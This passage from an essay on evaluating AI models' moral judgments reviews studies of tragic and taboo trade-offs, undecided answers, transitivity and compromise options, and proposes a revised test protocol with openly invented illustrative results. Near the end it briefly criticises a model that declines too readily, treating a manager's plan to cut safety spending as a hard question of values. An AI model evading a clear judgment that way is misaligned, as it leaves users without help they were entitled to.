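Every model rated tragic choices at least two points harder than taboo ones, which fits less well with Hubbard and colleagues' suggestion that the models did not recognise the tragic choices as tragic. A model that did not treat environmental protection or training for teenagers as sacred would have faced a taboo trade-off, and should have rated it easy. The suggestion works only if it is weakened, so that the models gave the second value some weight but less than the first, or if it is combined with the idea that their difficulty ratings were learned phrasing.

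If the data that Hubbard and colleagues posted include the models' answers to the Sacred Values Measure, they could help separate these readings. High scores for both values, like those the students gave safety and environmental protection, would count against the reading that a model fails to see the second value as sacred. A much lower score for the second value would support that reading, and a small gap in favour of safety would fit a mild preference. If the gap varied between runs, a model with a real ordering of values should choose safety more firmly in the runs where the gap was wider.

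High scores for both safety and nature would not settle whether the model holds both values sacred, because the Sacred Values Measure is itself a self-report. A model that had learned how people talk about difficult choices would probably also have learned to call both values inviolable.

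## Improving the test for AI models

Giving the questionnaire from the 2025 experiment to more models would not resolve most of the doubts about its results. A model could express indecision only by choosing the midpoint of the scale. The scenarios named the values at stake, only two scenarios were tragic, and none allowed a compromise. Other researchers have worked on each of these problems, though mostly with other kinds of dilemmas.

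### An undecided answer

A model that answers 4 may be torn, indifferent or unwilling to choose, so a separate option for indecision would help. *Who Gets the Kidney?* tested such an option with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models chose between two kidney patients in each of 14 scenarios, and in one version they could flip a coin instead. People used the coin at about the same rate across the scenarios, but the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it the most of the nine, though much less than people did.

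The models might have been avoiding the option to flip a coin rather than indecision itself. The study therefore replaced that option with four others: both patients deserved the kidney, neither did, they were too similar, or the model needed more information. The first three correspond to reasons for indecision that McElfresh and colleagues had modelled in people. Models rarely chose any of the four, although the wording somewhat affected the responses of Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

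Earlier answers in the same conversation also affected the models' choices. When each choice came in a fresh conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two scenarios, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so in one. The patients in those scenarios differed only in how much they drank, so the models probably flipped the coin because the patients were nearly equal, not because values conflicted. In a related task, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put lighter drinking ahead of youth when they could see their previous answers, and did the reverse when they could not.

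Changing the temperature did not change most choices. Most models seemed to reverse their choices in two scenarios, but the published figures look as if the results for those two scenarios were swapped between one set of runs and another.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, made models flip the coin more often. *Who Gets the Kidney?* fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on another ten from each person. The models never flipped the coin before fine-tuning but often did afterwards, and their accuracy in predicting people's answers rose from 41–46 per cent to 56–66 per cent. But in more than 60 per cent of the cases where the models flipped the coin, the person had made a choice, and the models did not flip it in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had.

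The study concludes that the models had not learned when people are undecided. That may be too harsh, because the prompts described the patients but not the person deciding. If people flipped the coin 30 per cent of the time whichever patients they saw, a model that did the same would still miss 70 per cent of their coin flips. And 70 per cent of its own coin flips would be in cases where the person had chosen a patient. It would be fairer to compare how often people and models flip the coin for similar pairs of patients.

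### Scenarios that hide the moral issue

Most tests of AI models, like Hanselmann and Tanner's scenarios, point out what is morally at stake. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. They found only one in which models had to pick out the morally relevant facts from a raw stream of information. Twenty-three papers assessed moral sensitivity in some way, and three tested whether models could tell that they needed more information.

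In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help makes a difference. They gave moral scenarios to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, which were also in the 2025 experiment. Each model listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information that would be useful. Members of the public answered the same questions. Several hundred other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task.

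The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. Four of the six models did better than people at finding the relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than people at any task. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 unpublished scenarios and removed morally loaded language. They also deliberately included irrelevant details, according to an earlier version of the paper (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025). This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did significantly worse than people at finding the relevant features, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as people.

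The change was moderate. Converted into probabilities, the published scores imply that assessors would prefer Claude's list of features to the human one about 54 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 41 per cent in the second. We can't attribute the whole change to the irrelevant details, because models may have seen the published scenarios during training, which would have helped them only in the first experiment. In both experiments, the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each scenario but used each model's first answer. This favoured people, but it does not explain why the models did worse in the second experiment.

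GPT-4o did about as well as people on this test and also matched the human order of difficulty most often in 2025, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst on both. Only three models were in both comparisons, so this could easily be a coincidence.

Even the second experiment asked respondents for morally relevant features, which told them that there were some. To find out whether a model notices a moral issue unprompted, a researcher would have to ask it for something other than moral features. For example, the researcher could give the model a school's maintenance reports, budget and minutes, with a fire inspector's warning somewhere in the middle, and ask it to recommend how to spend the money.

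### Choices that fit together

Two tragic scenarios are too few to show whether a model has an order of priorities. Wasson and colleagues tested for such an order by checking whether respondents' judgments were transitive. If a respondent judges physical harm to be worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disloyalty, she should also judge physical harm to be worse than disloyalty. If she does not, her answers do not fit any ranking of the three.

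In 36 of the 60 sets of choices that Wasson and colleagues collected, the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking of the seven kinds of violation. Random answers would fit a ranking only about once in 400 sets, because only 7! of the 2²¹ ways to answer the 21 questions in a set do so. However, at every level of severity, the examples of physical harm were more severe than the examples of disloyalty, so a model could have produced some of this order by responding to severity alone.

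A model might instead waver between several complete rankings. Write P(x,y) for the probability that it judges x worse than y. Any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z, so a mixture of rankings has to satisfy

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the left-hand side is 0.8 and the model passes, even though its most common answers form a cycle. If they are 1, 1 and 0.5, the left-hand side is 1.5 and the model fails. Seven kinds of violation add further conditions, and only 13 of the 60 sets met them all. A set failed if it broke even one condition, but the result is still a reason not to assume that variation in a model's answers reflects indecision between coherent moral outlooks.

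This test needs enough values to be informative. Random answers are transitive 75 per cent of the time with three values, but 12 per cent of the time with five values and ten pairs. Researchers should also test each order of presentation separately before averaging, because averaging can hide inconsistency.

### A compromise

An official choosing between safety and pollution control would probably ask whether she could do some of each. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides. The other reframed the problem, such as by including someone the original options had ignored. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma.

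People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often respondents chose them.

| Respondents | Options written by | Compromise | Reframed option | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 34.8% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| People | GPT-5 | 37.8% | 24.5% | 62.2% |
| Models | People | 25.9% | 15.0% | 41.0% |
| Models | GPT-5 | 52.1% | 29.9% | 82.0% |

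Someone choosing at random would pick one of the two added options half the time. People picked them slightly more often than that, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Models picked them less than half the time when people had written them and much more than half the time when GPT-5 had. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, which might explain some of the difference. But people's choices hardly changed between the groups, which makes it more likely that the models were responding to how the options were written. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that models may share a preference for a certain style. They also warn that their prompts stressed feasibility and resolving the conflict, which may have encouraged respondents to choose the added options.

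Researchers would learn the most from adding a compromise option to Hanselmann and Tanner's protocol if they offered it in every type of trade-off. Choosing the compromise in a tragic trade-off suggests that both values carry some weight. In a taboo trade-off, someone who holds safety sacred should refuse to give up half of a safety project for half of a new village square. A model that chooses the compromise in tragic, taboo and routine trade-offs alike may just tend to pick middle options. Researchers should run these trials separately from the main test, because a tragic trade-off is less tragic when a respondent can avoid sacrificing either value completely.

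### A revised protocol

The protocol proposed below combines methods from these studies with controls from earlier work. No one has yet tested it as a whole.

1. Write scenarios on five topics, such as a school, a clinic, a factory, a park and a library. For each topic, include a taboo, a tragic and a routine trade-off, plus a one-sided choice between two secular options. Have a pilot group rate how sacred and how attractive each option is.
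2. Begin with a test of noticing. Place the moral facts among ordinary documents, ask for a recommendation without mentioning ethics, and record whether the answer raises them. Use a second version without those facts to catch models that mention safety whatever they read.
3. Present each choice in a fresh conversation. Reverse the order of the options in half the runs.
4. Ask for a single rating of difficulty, before the choice in half the runs and after it in the other half. Ask about ambivalence and certainty separately.
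5. Let respondents choose either option or say that they are undecided. Ask those who are undecided for their reason, and then which option they would take if they had to.
6. Raise the stakes on the less popular side in steps until the choice switches or the steps run out.
7. In separate runs, add a compromise written by people to every type of trade-off.
8. Have a town council choose between five projects that most people in the pilot group treat as sacred, in all ten possible pairs. Check whether the choices fit one ranking or a mixture of rankings.
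9. Run each version at least 40 times per model, with the temperature fixed. Report every scenario separately.
10. Ask each human respondent to make the same choices in at least five sessions, with names and other small details changed.
11. Leave the Sacred Values Measure until last. Give it to people in their final session and to models in a separate conversation, so that it can't influence the choices.

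Steps 3 and 9 have some precedent. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) ran each prompt 50 times per model and posed each conflict between values in both directions, such as gaining privacy by giving up fairness and the reverse. They also found that the values models called important did not consistently match the models' priorities in a practical software task, which is a reason to include step 2 as well as direct questions.

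A topic has 16 versions if each of the three trade-offs has five levels of stakes and the one-sided choice has only one. At 40 runs per version, five topics need 3,200 runs per model, plus the extra runs for noticing, compromises and rankings. When a model's answers split evenly, the margin of error for a single version is about 15 percentage points, so 40 runs can show a clear preference but not a slight one.

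People can't answer thousands of times, and they remember their earlier answers. Each person could see each topic at only one level of stakes and return for the later sessions. Researchers should compare people's consistency with 69 per cent, the average for someone who answers by tossing a coin in all five sessions.

### One dilemma with invented results

In the earlier example, a head teacher can afford either sprinklers or a lift for pupils who use wheelchairs. The stakes rise with the number of pupils who need the lift. The next table gives invented results for three models, with 40 runs at each level. Each cell shows how many times the model chose the sprinklers, the lift and the undecided answer, in that order.

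| Pupils who need the lift | Insensitive | Settled preference | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, 20, 0 | 40, 0, 0 | 24, 0, 16 |
| 5 | 20, 20, 0 | 39, 0, 1 | 14, 3, 23 |
| 10 | 20, 20, 0 | 37, 1, 2 | 6, 5, 29 |
| 20 | 20, 20, 0 | 3, 35, 2 | 3, 12, 25 |
| 40 | 20, 20, 0 | 0, 40, 0 | 0, 22, 18 |

The same models also rate the difficulty of these choices and of others at the school.

| Average difficulty (1 to 7) | Insensitive | Settled preference | Undecided |
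|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided: stage lighting or a new sign | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Taboo: sprinklers or stage lighting | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Routine: stage lighting or a common room | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Tragic: sprinklers or a lift for 2 pupils | 3.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Tragic: sprinklers or a lift for 10 pupils | 3.1 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| Tragic: sprinklers or a lift for 40 pupils | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The insensitive model's choices split evenly, so they have the entropy of a coin flip, which a researcher could mistake for indecision. But suppose the model chose the sprinklers in all 20 runs that listed them first and the lift in all 20 that listed it first. Then it was choosing whichever option came first, and neither the number of pupils nor the type of trade-off affected its answers.

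A model could also be insensitive in a less obvious way, by only counting how many pupils each project would help. It would switch to the lift at some point, as the model with a settled preference does, but the taboo trade-off can show that it is only counting. If the researcher raises the number of pupils who use the school hall from 50 to 800, it will eventually give up the sprinklers for better stage lighting, while a model that treats safety as sacred will keep them.

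The model with a settled preference chooses the sprinklers in 37 of 40 runs when ten pupils need the lift, and rates the choice 5.1 for difficulty. Hubbard and colleagues distrusted this combination of uniform choices and high difficulty, but here the results at other levels help to explain it. The model switches to the lift when 20 pupils need it, so it was giving some weight to pupils' access even when it chose the sprinklers, and its difficulty ratings peak fairly close to that switch. If it had rated every tragic choice 5.1, whether two pupils needed the lift or forty, the rating would look more like a stock response.

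A model might also choose the sprinklers at every level because it puts preventing deaths ahead of access, whatever the numbers. That would still be a settled preference. To tell whether access mattered to the choice at all, the researcher would need to check the difficulty ratings and whether the model accepted a compromise.

The undecided model is undecided in most runs whether 5, 10 or 20 pupils need the lift. If it were simply treating the two projects as nearly equal, a fourfold increase in pupils should have led it to choose one. It seems more likely that the model has no clear way to weigh lives against access, and its stated reasons could help to confirm this. It rates the taboo trade-off as easy, so it does not rate every choice as difficult.

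Researchers should then compare the two question orders. If the model with a settled preference rated the tragic choice 5.3 before choosing and 4.9 afterwards, the order would hardly matter. If the rating after choosing were 2, most of the reported difficulty would disappear once the model had chosen, and an average across both orders would hide the drop.

### Whether models should hesitate as people do

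Researchers need human answers to learn what sensitivity looks like, but a model can be a good adviser without copying them. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, however, argues that because choices between patients often have no single correct answer, a model should reflect the range of answers people give, including their indecision. About 17 per cent of people's choices in the study went against the majority, compared with 0.2 to 6 per cent for eight models. Someone who receives one firm answer may not realise that many reasonable people would disagree with it.

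Yet matching a population's answers is an odd goal for a single adviser. If people split almost evenly between two patients, a model that matched them would answer almost at random, and two hospitals with identical cases could receive opposite advice. The model can instead tell users that opinion is divided, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* itself recommends showing several plausible answers with their frequencies. People also hesitate because they are tired or want to avoid responsibility, and it's hard to see why a model should imitate that. Kilov and colleagues compare this to mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce their mistakes.

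Consistency has clearer benefits. Patients with the same claim to a kidney should receive the same treatment, and a hospital can examine stable priorities and object to them. Snoswell and colleagues argue that evaluators should ask whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it agrees with a reference answer. To them, a reasonable model keeps its verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. Of the 69 papers they reviewed, 52 compared models with a reference answer, 28 measured consistency and 10 considered whether verdicts were reasonable.

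But a model can be consistent and still be wrong, and a widely used model repeats its mistake across many users. Wasson and colleagues suggest that the right standard depends on how the model is used. A single ranking may suit high-stakes work governed by a protocol, while a model with many different users may need to accommodate several rankings.

Declining to recommend an option would leave the decision with the people who have to live with it. This seems right when the answer depends on the user's own values. When facts are missing, the model can ask for them. But someone still has to allocate the kidney, and a doctor who gets no recommendation may decide less carefully than the model would have. A model can also decline too readily, for example by telling a manager that cutting safety spending to pay for a nicer lobby is a difficult question of values.

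A model that advises individuals should probably treat the same case the same way each time, say how close it thinks the choice is, and leave the decision to the user when reasonable values support different choices. In the revised protocol, such a model might give the undecided answer in all 40 runs of a tragic trade-off and in no run of a taboo one. People's answers would vary much more, so researchers should not mark a model down merely because its answers are spread differently from those of people.
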